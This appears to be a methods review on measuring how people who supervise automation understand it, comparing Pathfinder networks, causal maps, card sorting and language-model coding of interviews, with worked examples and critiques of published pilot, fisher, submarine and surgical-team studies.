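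The number of shared links is a weak measure by itself because it doesn't penalize extra links. A student who gave every pair the same rating would keep all 28 links and so share every link in the expected model. Judging from the published averages, the expected model had about eight links, so this student would score about 0.29 for overall similarity, not far below the basic group's average of 0.32. The students with fuller training also had about one more link each, which by chance alone would account for roughly a third of their advantage in shared links.

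The result for similarity within the groups looks stronger, with a reported *p* of 0.001, but it also needs caution. Each student's score was an average of comparisons with the other 23 students in the group, so every network in the group contributed to every score. The researchers' t-test assumes independent scores, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

The students may not have learned much from the slides. Guessing would give five correct answers out of ten, and the basic group averaged 5.33. Fifteen of the 48 students fell below the coherence threshold. The researchers still analysed everyone's data because both groups' averages were above it, which they took as a sign of adequate understanding. That seems generous, since ten of the 24 students in the basic group fell below the threshold.

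The duplicate ratings are probably the most useful result for anyone planning a study. The same student gave two different answers for more than half the pairs, and the average difference across all pairs was about 0.8 of a scale point. In the worked example, a one-point change moved similarity from 0.75 to 1. Averaging the two ratings should help, but researchers should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the presence or absence of a single link in one person's network. The developers recommend at least 20 concepts, and this study had eight.

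### Experience and the network

In the FAA study, Schvaneveldt and colleagues asked 34 qualified pilots to rate all 231 pairs of 22 items of flight information, such as airspeed, fuel status and wind. Fifteen pilots had between 100 and 950 hours of flying time, and 19 had between 1,000 and 20,400. The researchers averaged the ratings in each group and built a network from each average.

Experience made little difference to the pilots' networks. The less experienced pilots' network had 29 links and the more experienced pilots' had 28. They shared 21, where chance alone would produce only three or four. Dividing the shared links by the 36 distinct links gives a similarity of 0.58. Several of the differences arose where both groups had connected the same three items, but with different pairs of links. Across all 34 pilots, the items with the most links were course, altitude, airspeed and engine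 power, as a flying instructor would expect.

This could mean that pilots form a stable picture of flight early in their careers. But other results in the same report suggest that the task missed something that changes with experience. In another task, 27 pilots, some of whom also did the relatedness ratings, rated how important each item was in each phase of flight. The more experienced pilots gave communication with controllers and other aircraft higher priority in some phases. Averaging may also have hidden differences between individuals. None of the 22 items was an automation mode, so the study provides little evidence about whether experience improves pilots' mental models of automation.

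Experience did matter among fighter pilots, though mainly at the beginning. In *Knowledge Acquisition in Distributed Mission Training*, Schvaneveldt, Tucker and colleagues had 84 pilots rate the relatedness of 21 concepts from air-to-air combat. Pilots with more hours gave more coherent ratings and had networks closer to those of six experts, but both correlations with hours were only 0.23. When the researchers removed the eight least experienced pilots, who had 80 to 105 hours in fighters, the correlations were no longer significant.

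Those novices also changed most during a week of simulator training. Their average coherence rose from 0.34 to 0.48, and the average correlation between their ratings and the experts' rose from 0.38 to 0.56. Only seven of them completed the second round, and one pilot, whose correlation went from −0.11 to 0.48, accounted for about two-fifths of the gain. The change was much less visible in the networks, whose average similarity to the experts' rose from 0.06 to 0.11 after subtracting the value expected by chance. Pathfinder discards most of the ratings, so it makes sense to report the correlation between the raw ratings as well.

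A later study of the same kind of training, Rowe, Schvaneveldt and Bennett's *Measuring Pilot Knowledge in Training* (2007), had complete ratings from 61 F-16 pilots. Coherence rose from 0.448 to 0.497, and the pilots' average correlation with the single most coherent expert rose from 0.325 to 0.347. The researchers reported the increase in correlation as significant, but not the change measured against the experts' average. They suggest that averaging may remove details that matter for tracking changes in knowledge. However, their significance levels match one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would put the increase in similarity to the single expert at about *p* = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither study compared the trained pilots with others who rated the pairs twice without training, so practice at the rating task may explain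 some of the gains.

The ratings can still be useful for training even when the overall scores barely change. Schvaneveldt, Tucker and colleagues added up the differences between the novices' and experts' average ratings for each concept, then ranked the concepts by the total. An instructor could use such a list to decide what to cover in briefings.

### Designing menus from pilots' ratings

A network can be used to design a system as well as to assess the people who use it. In *Cognitive networks as a guide to menu organization*, Paap and Roske-Hofstrand (1986) derived a network from a sample of pilots and used it to arrange the menus of a flight management system, the computer crews use to plan and control a flight. They built three versions from the network, differing in how many extra paths led to the same panel, and a fourth from a design team's recommendations. Four pilots trained on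 each version by finding the panels they needed to answer questions about various scenarios.

The pilots using the network-based version with the most extra paths took less time per question than the other three groups. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and this menu differed from the design team's both in following the pilots' own organisation and in offering many routes to each panel. To separate the effects of these differences, the study would have needed a version of the design team's menu with equally many routes.

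The FAA study suggests a similar use. Its pilots grouped fuel status with distance to the next waypoint, so Schvaneveldt and colleagues propose a map that shows how far the aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Designing such a map requires knowing that pilots think about the two together, but not why.

### What an unlabelled link leaves out

The reason for a rating matters a great deal when the purpose is to find dangerous misunderstandings. In the FAA study, airspeed and engine power had an average rating of 8.3 out of 9, and 25 of the 34 individual networks linked them. A pilot who knows that the autothrottle stops controlling speed in HOLD would rate the pair highly, and so would one who believes, as the Asiana pilot did, that it will resume control by itself. Adding "autothrottle" and "HOLD mode" to the list would not necessarily help, because both pilots could rate these as closely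 related too and produce identical networks, even though one holds a belief that contributed to a crash.

The same problem affects the NASA study. A student who thought the autopilot recognised an intruder partly by its colour might have produced the same link, and received the same score against the expected model, as one who knew that the colour could make collision avoidance fail.

An ordinary Pathfinder link has no direction, so it cannot show whether the supervisor thinks A affects B or B affects A. It also does not show whether one thing raises or lowers the other, or under what conditions. Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt acknowledged that anyone who uses such a network as a psychological model without interpreting its links has to assume that the structure reflects meaningful relations, or at least the associations that stand out most to the person.

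A short interview after the rating task can recover some of the missing meaning. The researcher shows the supervisor each surviving link and asks what connects the two concepts and when that connection would no longer hold. The students in the NASA study had about 11 links each, so the interview would have covered about 11 pairs instead of 28. The researcher should also ask about any safety-critical pair that Pathfinder deleted, since the supervisor may hold a firm but false belief about that pair too.

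## Causal mapping

The arrows in a causal map have a direction and a sign, which Pathfinder links lack. A pilot who knew about the exception in Boeing's autothrottle would draw an arrow with a minus sign from "HOLD mode" to "automatic speed control". The Asiana pilot would presumably have left that arrow out.

Supervisors in other industries need causal knowledge too. According to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, control-room operators have to work out causes and effects to explain a plant's behaviour, and they run mental simulations to anticipate its future states.

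### Reading a map

Suppose two supervisors of the fictitious NASA autopilot map three concepts: the steepness of the encounter angle (E), the reliability of collision avoidance (R) and the need to take over (T). They rate each possible arrow from −3 (the first concept strongly lowers the second) to +3 (the first strongly raises the second), with 0 for no direct effect.

| Arrow | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 |
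|---|---|---|
| E → R | −2 | 0 |
| R → T | −3 | −3 |
| E → T | 0 | +1 |
| R → E, T → E and T → R | 0 | 0 |

To find the effect of a chain of arrows, the researcher multiplies their signs. Supervisor 1 believes that steeper angles make collision avoidance less reliable, and that lower reliability makes a takeover more necessary. Both arrows are negative, so their product is positive, and steeper angles increase the need to take over. Supervisor 2 connects steeper angles directly to the need to take over with one positive arrow and gives no reason for the link.

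The two supervisors would probably behave alike in routine flying. But if engineers fix the fault and announce that steep angles no longer affect collision avoidance, Supervisor 1 can drop the arrow from E to R and stop expecting trouble. Supervisor 2, whose map lacks that arrow, may keep taking over unnecessarily.

A chain that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. Suppose a pilot believes that relying on the autopilot reduces practice at flying by hand, that practice raises confidence, and that confidence reduces reliance on the autopilot. This loop has an even number of minus signs, so it is reinforcing, and more reliance leads to still more reliance. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and it counteracts a change. For example, a pilot might believe that high workload leads pilots to use the autopilot more, which lowers their workload.

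Researchers also count the arrows at each concept. *Ecosystems in the Mind*, a study of people's maps of a Turkish wetland, defines a concept's outdegree as the sum of the strengths of its outgoing arrows, ignoring their signs. Indegree is the same sum for incoming arrows. In Supervisor 1's map, R has an indegree of 2 and an outdegree of 3. In Supervisor 2's map its indegree is 0, so the map doesn't show what might make collision avoidance unreliable. A researcher looking for gaps in a supervisor's understanding could start with concepts like R, which affect others but have no causes on the map.

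An arrow's sign and strength only make sense if the concepts it links can increase or decrease, so several of the NASA concepts would need rewording. "Autopilot" could become "time flown on autopilot", and "intruder color" could become "how well the intruder's colour blends into the background". Even then, one signed arrow cannot show that collision avoidance works worst at moderate angles, or that it fails only when the angle is steep and the other aircraft is fast. The researcher has to add a concept for the combination or ask about it afterwards.

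A concept map can look much like a causal map, but its links may stand for any relation. "Collision avoidance is part of the autopilot" and "climb comes before cruise" both belong in a concept map, but neither means that one thing raises or lowers another, so a researcher cannot multiply signs along such links to get a prediction. The name a study gives its map does not reliably show which kind it is, so readers need to check what the researchers told participants an arrow meant.

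### Drawing, filling in a matrix and coding interviews

In freehand mapping, the supervisor arranges concepts on paper or a screen and draws the arrows that seem important. One way to begin is to put "need to take over" in the middle and ask what makes it more or less likely, then what affects those factors.

People can draw causal maps without a researcher present. In *Developing shared qualitative models for complex systems*, Moon and Browne (2020) had coral-reef specialists do so after reading two pages of instructions and watching a ten-minute video. The specialists rated the strength of each arrow from 1 to 5 and their confidence in it as low, medium or high. Confidence ratings would also be valuable with supervisors, because a pilot's confident false belief is probably more dangerous than a guess. The task took 60 per cent of participants between one and five hours, although they also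 had to find publications that supported their arrows.

Software can determine whether participants produce a causal map. *Cognitive-affective maps extended logic* (Fenn, Gouret and colleagues, 2025) presents a program in which participants connect concepts with lines rated from −3 to +3, and the researcher decides whether to allow arrows. Without arrows, a negative line means only that more of one thing goes with less of the other.

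In the matrix method, the concepts appear as both rows and columns, and the supervisor enters a number from −3 to +3 in each cell to show how the row concept affects the column concept. Three concepts need 6 answers and eight need 56, twice as many as in pairwise rating, because each pair has two directions. Since the supervisor considers every possible arrow, a 0 should mean "no effect", whereas a missing arrow in a freehand drawing may also mean "I didn't think of it". The instructions must ask for direct effects only. Otherwise Supervisor 1 might enter +2 for E → T, since steep angles do lead to takeovers by making collision avoidance unreliable.

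Researchers can also build maps from interviews by marking each causal claim in the transcript. If a pilot says, "It tends to miss traffic at steep angles, so I keep my hands near the controls," the coder records that E lowers R and that lower R raises T. Pyrko and Dörfler, in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, describe using a draft map to guide the coding and revising the map as the coding proceeds. They then merge the maps of different interviewees to study how their accounts fit together. But a merged map, like an average of experts' ratings, can describe a view that nobody holds. Merging the two supervisors' maps, for example, would give three arrows, and neither supervisor believes in all three.

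Interviews let supervisors use their own words, but coders have to interpret them. When van den Broek and colleagues coded interviews with Tanzanian fishers, two coders agreed on 73 per cent of their codes, below the conventional standard of 80 per cent. The interviewees also said so little about how strong each effect was that the researchers gave up coding it. A study that needs the sign and strength of each effect should therefore ask for them directly.

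### Does asking about every arrow help?

Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004), in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared freehand mapping with a procedure in which participants judged the causal relations between concepts pair by pair. The pairwise procedure produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it more difficult, less engaging and less representative than freehand mapping.

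The extra arrows may be beliefs that people forget to draw, or answers they make up because someone asked. Participants considered the pairwise task less representative, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Checking further is hard in business strategy, where no one has a correct map to compare with.

*A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on household objects, with 226 and 255 people recruited online. Everyone received labelled diagrams of the objects and a table of what each part did. The first experiment used four lamps and torches with four to six parts each. The second used ten objects, such as a bicycle and a toilet, with five to twelve parts each, and each person saw three of them.

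One group drew arrows between the parts' functions. The other answered questions such as whether a lamp's bulb would still give light if someone removed the electrical outlet. The researchers counted a "no" as a causal link. They then deleted any direct link between two parts that were also connected through a third, except where the parts on the route affected each other in both directions. They compared the results with correct maps that they had agreed on and checked against expert sources.

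| Measure | Lamps: drawing | Lamps: removal questions | Ten objects: drawing | Ten objects: removal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links per map | 4.69 | 6.96 | 8.40 | 21.82 |
| Hit rate (share of true links found) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| False-alarm rate (share of absent links reported) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.46 | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Bias, *c* | 0.55 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

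Sensitivity measures how well people tell true links from absent ones, and bias measures their general readiness to report a link. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

A positive *c* means that people tend to leave links out. Removal questions made people more willing to report links and better at telling true links from false ones. The advantage in sensitivity was smaller for the ten objects, and when the researchers tested each object separately, it was statistically significant for only three.

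The benefit of removal questions in a study of supervisors also depends on how many of the possible links are true. Suppose that 10 of the 56 possible links among eight concepts are true, and that the rates from the second experiment apply. Removal questions would then find about 5 true links and add 11 false ones, while drawing would find 3 and add 4. About a third of the links from removal questions would be true, compared with two-fifths of those from drawing. Removal questions are still the better choice if the aim is to avoid missing a belief, but the supervisor should confirm each link on the map before it is treated as a finding.

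Drawing was also easier to get wrong. The researchers excluded 31 people from the first experiment and 22 from the second, all from the drawing groups, because every map they drew was either empty or broke the instructions. Leaving them out probably made drawing look better than it was.

These experiments did not measure quite what a researcher wants to know about supervisors, because participants had the diagram and table in front of them throughout and could work out the answers on the spot. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest that people may construct causal models in response to the method rather than store fixed ones. If so, a series of careful questions may produce a better model than the one a pilot would use with seconds to act. For a study of what pilots will do in an emergency, it makes sense to have them draw first and answer the questions afterwards, and to keep the two maps separate.

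Removal questions suit automation in one respect, because supervisors have to think about what still works when something fails. But the rule for deleting links would distort some beliefs. A pilot might think that a steep angle makes collision avoidance unreliable and also leaves less time to react. The rule would delete the direct arrow from E to T, and the map would lose the belief about reaction time. The questions also don't show whether a link is positive or negative, or how strong it is, so the researcher has to collect that information separately.

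### M-Tool

Most mapping tasks require people to read and write, but the mapping program M-Tool uses pictures and recorded instructions. For one M-Tool task, van den Broek and colleagues chose 15 causes of changes in Lake Victoria's fish stock. Participants watch a demonstration, copy a practice map and hear a description of each picture. They then drag the pictures they consider relevant onto the screen and connect them with arrows of three widths, which show the strength of each influence. The recorded instructions also help with literate participants, because everyone hears the same words.

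To test the tool, the researchers interviewed 30 fishers and then had each of them make a map. They did the interviews first because the pictures would have suggested possible answers.

| Measure | Interview | M-Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.7 minutes | 23.3 minutes |
| Causes mentioned or included | 3.70 | 8.87 |
| Connections per cause | 1.31 | 1.38 |

The maps contained 78 per cent of the causes and 55 per cent of the connections from the interviews, which the researchers took as evidence that both methods measured the same mental models. The 78 per cent is less impressive given that the fishers used 59 per cent of the available pictures on average, so choosing that many at random would have matched about 59 per cent of the causes. The coders also ignored 13 mentions of topics that had no picture, such as foreign fishers, and counting them could only have lowered the agreement.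 The match in connections is stronger evidence, because there are many more possible connections than causes.

It is harder to say why the maps had more than twice as many causes. The pictures may have reminded fishers of things they believed, or made them feel they ought to use most of what was on the screen. The fishers also spent nearly three times as long on the map. *Ecosystems in the Mind* cautions against comparing the sizes of maps from different interviewers, because size depends on how long the interview lasts and how skilled the interviewer is.

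In a second study, 185 other fishers made maps. The odds of including any given cause were 1.35 times as high among those with at least some education beyond primary school. Earlier studies had linked education to more complex mental models, so van den Broek and colleagues took this as evidence in the tool's favour. But more educated fishers may also have been more comfortable with a tablet, and a map with more causes is not necessarily more accurate. Neither study scored the maps against a correct one, so neither tested whether M-Tool can detect a false belief about a system.

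### The distance between two maps

Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed measures for comparing different people's maps and for tracking changes in one person's beliefs. The distance ratio, which grew out of their work, is the sum of the differences between two maps divided by the largest sum possible. For *n* concepts with strengths from −3 to +3,

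distance = Σ |*a*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢⱼ| / [6*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *a*ᵢⱼ and *b*ᵢⱼ are the strengths that the two people give to the arrow from concept *i* to concept *j*. The 6 is the gap between −3 and +3. A distance of 0 means identical maps and 1 means maps as different as possible.

The two supervisors differ by 2 on E → R, by 0 on R → T and by 1 on E → T. The sum is 3, and the largest possible sum for three concepts is 6 × 3 × 2 = 36, so the distance is 3/36, or 0.08. This looks like near-perfect agreement, even though Supervisor 2 lacks the link that explains why the automation fails.

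The distance is so small partly because shared zeros count as agreement. Both supervisors entered 0 for three of the six arrows, and each of those cells adds 6 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. With five more concepts that neither supervisor connected to anything, the distance would fall to 3/336, or less than 0.01. A blank map would be only 0.14 from Supervisor 1's. Someone who wrongly believed that steep angles make collision avoidance more reliable, and entered +2 instead of −2, would be only 0.11 away. Some versions of the formula can add a penalty for opposite signs.

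Researchers should therefore also report the share of links in common, as they do for Pathfinder networks. The two supervisors share one of three distinct arrows, a share of 0.33. For a safety study, it is even better to list the arrows on which a supervisor and the referent disagree, starting with those that describe failures.

The calculation becomes less certain when people choose their own concepts. If a map has no "encounter angle", the person who made it may think the angle has no effect or may never have considered it. Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, insisted that researchers state how they interpret such missing information. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, compared two textbook maps of a growing business, one with 8 concepts and 11 links and the other with 13 concepts and 17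 links. The maps had six concepts and three links in common, so the result of comparing them depends heavily on how the missing items are interpreted.

Schaffernicht and Groesser counted one difference for each link that appeared in only one map. This gave 22 differences and a distance of about 0.11, so they called the maps highly similar. But under the settings they list for the formula, every possible link involving a concept found in only one map counts as a difference. Counted that way, the same maps have 156 differences out of a possible 212, and the distance is 0.74.

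Schaffernicht and Groesser's main objection was that the distance ratio does not account for feedback loops. Both maps contained the same four loops, but one map described them in more detail. Removing a single link can break a loop and change the predictions drawn from the whole map, while barely changing the distance ratio. A researcher studying how supervisors expect a system to behave over time should compare the loops separately.

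### Coding interviews with language models

Coding causal claims by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving the work to large language models. In *The Agentic Leash*, Akash and colleagues (2026) have the model first list the nouns in a text, then pick out those that act as causal variables, and finally assign signed weights to the links between them. This produces a fuzzy cognitive map, a weighted causal map that a computer can run forward to see what state it settles into. They demonstrated the method on a newspaper article about ChatGPT. An argument set out in an article is probably easier to code than a pilot's half-finished sentences.

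A language model might also use background knowledge of aircraft to add links that a supervisor never stated. If Supervisor 2 mentioned steep angles and unreliable collision avoidance in neighbouring sentences, the model could connect them and so hide the gap the study was designed to find. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) describes a partial safeguard. The model checks every ordered pair of concepts for evidence of a positive, negative or absent influence, and it can quote the text that justifies each link, so a researcher can check whether the supervisor stated it.

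Tests of accuracy need a way to score maps that differ in wording. One coder may write "misses traffic" where another writes "collision avoidance fails", and exact matching would count these as different concepts. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) tests similarity measures meant to avoid the limitations of earlier ones. The study used the Elo system from chess to rank machine-made maps by people's choices between pairs, then compared this ranking with those the measures produced.

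Botello, Llinas and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, since surpassed by newer models, could find variables, links, signs and feedback loops in three narratives. The narratives were based on well-known patterns from the study of complex systems, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data. A supervisor's mistaken beliefs follow no textbook pattern, so success on these narratives may not carry over to such beliefs.

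Causal Map (2025), a company that develops software for this kind of analysis, reported encouraging results from its own study of how well models identify causal claims in text. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it uses the models only to find the claims and leaves people to build the overall picture. In *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*, Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan automate more of the process by having an AI interviewer collect the accounts before a model codes them.

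When researchers compare groups, coding errors that are more common in one group are a worse problem than errors that are frequent in all of them. Causal Map reports that Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bengali hosts in Bangladesh, and found that language models' coding errors were "not random with respect to the characteristics of the interview subjects". They recommended training a dedicated model on transcripts coded by trained researchers. If a language model missed more causal claims from novice pilots because they expressed themselves less clearly, the novices' mental models would look simpler than they are. Researchers can check for this by coding a sample of transcripts from each group by hand and comparing the language model's error rates before they compare the maps.

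## Card sorting

Card sorting requires a simpler judgement than causal mapping, because the supervisor does not have to decide what affects what, or how strongly. However, a pile shows only that the supervisor grouped certain concepts together, so the researcher has to find out why.

### Open, closed and repeated sorts

In an open sort, supervisors group cards into as many piles as they like and name each pile, which shows the distinctions they draw unprompted. *Mental Models for Effective Training* (Hubal, 2009) describes a study by Weiser and Shertz in which novice programmers grouped programs by area of application, experts grouped them by algorithm, and managers grouped them by who would write them. None of these groupings was wrong, and a pilot and an engineer might likewise sort an autopilot's functions differently without either misunderstanding the system.

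In a closed sort, the researcher names the piles. This shows less about how supervisors organise the subject, but their answers can be right or wrong. For example, a researcher could ask pilots to sort cards naming an aircraft's protective features into three piles: "works in HOLD", "does not work in HOLD" and "don't know". The Asiana pilot would presumably have put the wake-up feature in the first pile.

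In a repeated sort, the supervisor sorts the same cards several times, using a new criterion each time. *Using Repeated Single-Criterion Card Sorting to Elicit User Perceptions and Constructs* (de Quincey, 2025) describes a protocol with 8 to 20 cards. Participants may use only one criterion at a time, so someone who proposes "big and expensive" sorts once by size and once by cost. When they run out of criteria, the researcher picks two cards at random and asks how they differ. A supervisor who sorts automation modes by phase of flight and by what they control, but never by when they stop working, may not think much about failure conditions.

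Some researchers have used the number of sorts a person can produce as a rough measure of knowledge, but several of those sorts may be nearly identical. *Making sense of card sorting data* (Fincher and Tenenberg, 2005) describes how Fossum and Haller tried to solve this problem by measuring how much each person's sorts differed. Randomly generated sorts scored very high on this measure, so variety alone is not evidence of understanding.

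### Recording labels and reasons

Suppose two supervisors sort the eight concepts from the NASA autopilot study.

| | First pile | Second pile | Third pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 1 | autopilot, speed change, heading change, landing gear | route optimization | collision avoidance, encounter angle, intruder color |
| Sort 2 | autopilot, route optimization, collision avoidance | speed change, heading change, landing gear | encounter angle, intruder color |

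One supervisor might label their piles of cards "flying the aircraft", "planning" and "avoiding traffic", while another might use "the automation and its big jobs", "handling the aircraft" and "facts about the other aircraft". The first has sorted by purpose, and the second by the kind of thing each card names. They may still believe the same things about the autopilot, and one person could produce both sorts if asked to repeat the task. Without the labels, a researcher might mistake different sorting criteria for different mental models.

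Labels can mislead too if the researcher considers them apart from the cards. Fincher and Tenenberg report that Deibel and colleagues compared piles that student programmers had labelled with words such as "difficult" or "hard", and found little similarity between the cards in them.

The researcher also needs to hear the supervisor's reasons, because a pile, like a Pathfinder link, doesn't show why its members go together. Two supervisors could group encounter angle with collision avoidance for different reasons and both label the pile "avoiding traffic". The best time to ask about each pile is while the cards are still on the table.

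*Card Sorting*, a review of common practice, advises researchers to tell participants the purpose of the sort and to describe each item, perhaps on the back of its card, because people may interpret the items differently. In studies of supervisors, the descriptions should not reveal the knowledge being tested, as a card would if it explained encounter angle as "a possible cause of failed collision avoidance".

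### From piles to a cluster tree

To combine several people's sorts, the researcher counts how often each pair of cards ended up in the same pile. The co-occurrence of cards *i* and *j* is

*S*ᵢⱼ = (number of people who put *i* and *j* together) / (number of people who saw both cards).

Subtracting this from 1 gives a distance. Suppose that six of ten supervisors produce Sort 1 and the other four produce Sort 2.

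| Pairs | Number of pairs | Co-occurrence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed change, heading change and landing gear with one another; encounter angle with intruder color | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| autopilot with speed change, heading change or landing gear; collision avoidance with encounter angle or intruder color | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| autopilot, route optimization and collision avoidance with one another | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
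| all others | 16 | 0 | 1 |

A clustering program starts with every card on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. With average linkage, a common choice, the distance between two clusters is the mean distance between their members. Here the program first joins the pairs at distance 0. At 0.4, autopilot joins the cluster of speed change, heading change and landing gear. Collision avoidance joins encounter angle and intruder color at the same distance. Route optimization is then 0.87 from the collision-avoidance cluster and 0.90 from the autopilot cluster, so it joins the collision-avoidance cluster. The last two clusters merge at 0.95.

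The researcher gets groups by cutting this tree at some height. Cutting it into three clusters reproduces Sort 1 exactly and hides how the other four supervisors sorted the cards. Cutting it into two clusters puts route optimization with encounter angle and intruder color, which none of the ten supervisors did.

Where route optimization falls also depends on the clustering rule. Under single linkage, which measures distance by the closest pair of members, the card is equally far from both clusters. Nawaz (2012) makes the general point that the choice of analysis matters most for the cards people disagree about. Those may be the cards of most interest in a safety study.

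Researchers can choose where to cut the cluster tree by using the average number of groups people made, or the gap statistic, which measures how much tighter the clusters are than they would be in data with no real groups. Ballweg, Pohl and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They had 20 people group 69 small network diagrams and used average linkage on the 16 complete sets of answers. Both methods indicated eight clusters. In the autopilot example, the average number of piles is three, so cutting at the average would only reproduce the majority's sort. A researcher should therefore look for subgroups among the supervisors before pooling their answers.

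### Measuring agreement between two sorts

Sort 1 puts 9 pairs of cards together and Sort 2 puts 7 together. Of the 12 pairs that at least one sort puts together, 4 appear in both, a share of 0.33. Both sorts keep the other 16 pairs apart. If those count as agreement, the sorts agree on 20 of all 28 pairs, or 0.71. How similar the two supervisors appear therefore depends on whether the measure counts pairs that both keep apart.

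The choice of index can also change who appears to understand the system better. Suppose Sort 2 is the referent, and a third supervisor groups only encounter angle and intruder color, leaving each of the other six cards on its own.

| Agreement with Sort 2 | Sort 1 | Third supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Common pairs, out of those either sort makes | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Pairs treated alike, out of all 28 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
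| Correlation, with 1 for "together" and 0 for "apart" | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Cards to move to turn one sort into the other | 2 | 4 |

The third supervisor grouped almost nothing, yet scores higher on overall agreement and slightly higher on correlation. Pairs of cards that neither sort groups together inflate these scores, much as shared zeros do in causal maps.

The last row shows the edit distance, which Fincher and Tenenberg credit to Deibel and colleagues. Moving autopilot and collision avoidance to the pile with route optimization turns Sort 1 into Sort 2. These two moves change 8 of the 28 pairs, although they seem like a small difference.

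For most studies of supervisors, the share of common pairs is therefore the safer choice, reported with the number of piles and the result expected by chance. Randomly assigning the cards to piles of the same sizes would give Sorts 1 and 2 an average of 2.25 common pairs, so the 4 they have are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

### Sorts by operators and surgical teams

Shobe and Fiore's *Assessing Knowledge Structures* describes an open sort by submarine officers. The officer of the deck controls the boat by interpreting data from its sensors and computers, a task similar in many ways to supervising automation. Forty qualified officers and 50 students sorted 20 cards, each naming a type of information available for navigation and safety. The students sorted them in the first week of a 12-week course and again at the end. The researchers coded each pair of cards as 1 or 0, then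 correlated the results between participants and with a composite of four experts.

| Average correlation | Students before | Students after | Qualified officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With others in the same group | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| With the expert composite | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The students' agreement with the experts rose, closing nearly half of the gap between them and the qualified officers. This is encouraging for card sorting as a measure of training, but the study, like those of fighter pilots, had no untrained comparison group. Its test of similarity between participants also has the same weakness as the NASA study's, because it treated more than 8,000 overlapping comparisons among 90 people as independent. The paper also gives the number of pairs as 210, but 20 cards make only 190. The extra 20 may be each card paired with itself, which would tend to raise all the correlations.

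The officers also ranked the cards by importance in different situations, such as shallow water with an enemy present. Even the qualified officers ranked some items differently from the experts. Sorting the cards into piles alone would not have shown these differences, and a ranking is easy to add once the cards are laid out.

Whether a card sort detects expertise can depend on what the cards describe. Hubal had Army electronics maintainers sort 39 cards about test equipment, some describing the equipment and others its functions. In the statistical analysis, experts' sorts differed from novices' for the function cards but not for the description cards. A researcher studying supervisors should probably include cards for what the automation does as well as for its parts.

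In *Constructing a mental model of automation levels* (2020), 25 people sorted cards about driving automation. Their piles suggested three levels: functions that only inform the driver, systems that intervene in or control steering and speed, and vehicles that need no driver. The well-known taxonomies divide the middle level further, partly according to whether the driver must keep watching the road. A driver who ignores that division might stop watching when it is still necessary. However, putting two systems in one pile does not prove that a driver would supervise them in the same way.

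Closed sorts can show whether a team agrees on who does what. In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016) studied 20 surgical teams of six before two simulated operations. Each member put 20 tasks in order and assigned each one to the anaesthetic, surgical or nursing subteam. Average agreement was 87 per cent on the order and 70 per cent on responsibility. Most members of each subteam thought their own subteam was responsible for checking the patient's position on the table.

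The two percentages are not directly comparable. The score for order gives partial credit for near misses, so two people who arranged 20 cards at random would score about 65 per cent on average. For responsibility, random choices among three subteams would give about 33 per cent. Allowing for chance, the teams agreed only slightly more on order than on responsibility.

Some of the disagreement about responsibility may not be real either. Participants could choose only one subteam for each task, so two people who both thought a task was shared might have given different answers. Pilots would have the same difficulty deciding whether "keeping a safe speed" belongs to them or to the autothrottle, so the researcher should offer a pile for shared tasks.

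The surgical teams sorted their cards after reading about the case and before starting work. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* likewise recommends a sort before the team's briefing, so the researcher can see what the members thought before they heard from each other.

### Sorting only some of the cards

When a list of cards is long, researchers often give each participant a random selection. Until recently there was little evidence on whether this changes the results. *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) tested the practice with 160 British residents in four groups of 40. Two groups sorted cards naming electrical goods, and the other two sorted banking terms. For each topic, one group received all 50 cards, and each person in the other group received a random 30.

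| Full set compared with random 30 | Electrical goods | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between co-occurrence matrices | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between clusters (adjusted mutual information) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Median time, full set | 10.6 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Median time, random 30 | 9.1 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Themes among the pile labels, full set | 39 | 93 |
| Themes among the pile labels, random 30 | 59 | 91 |

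Adjusted mutual information is 1 when two sets of clusters are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Kuric and colleagues concluded that random selections of cards give similar co-occurrence matrices but can change the categories people create. With fewer electrical goods to sort, some participants began to sort by size. "Small" and "large" each appeared eight times in their labels and never in the labels of the group with the full set. Common themes also became less common and some rare themes became more common, which could make a group of supervisors look more divided than it is.

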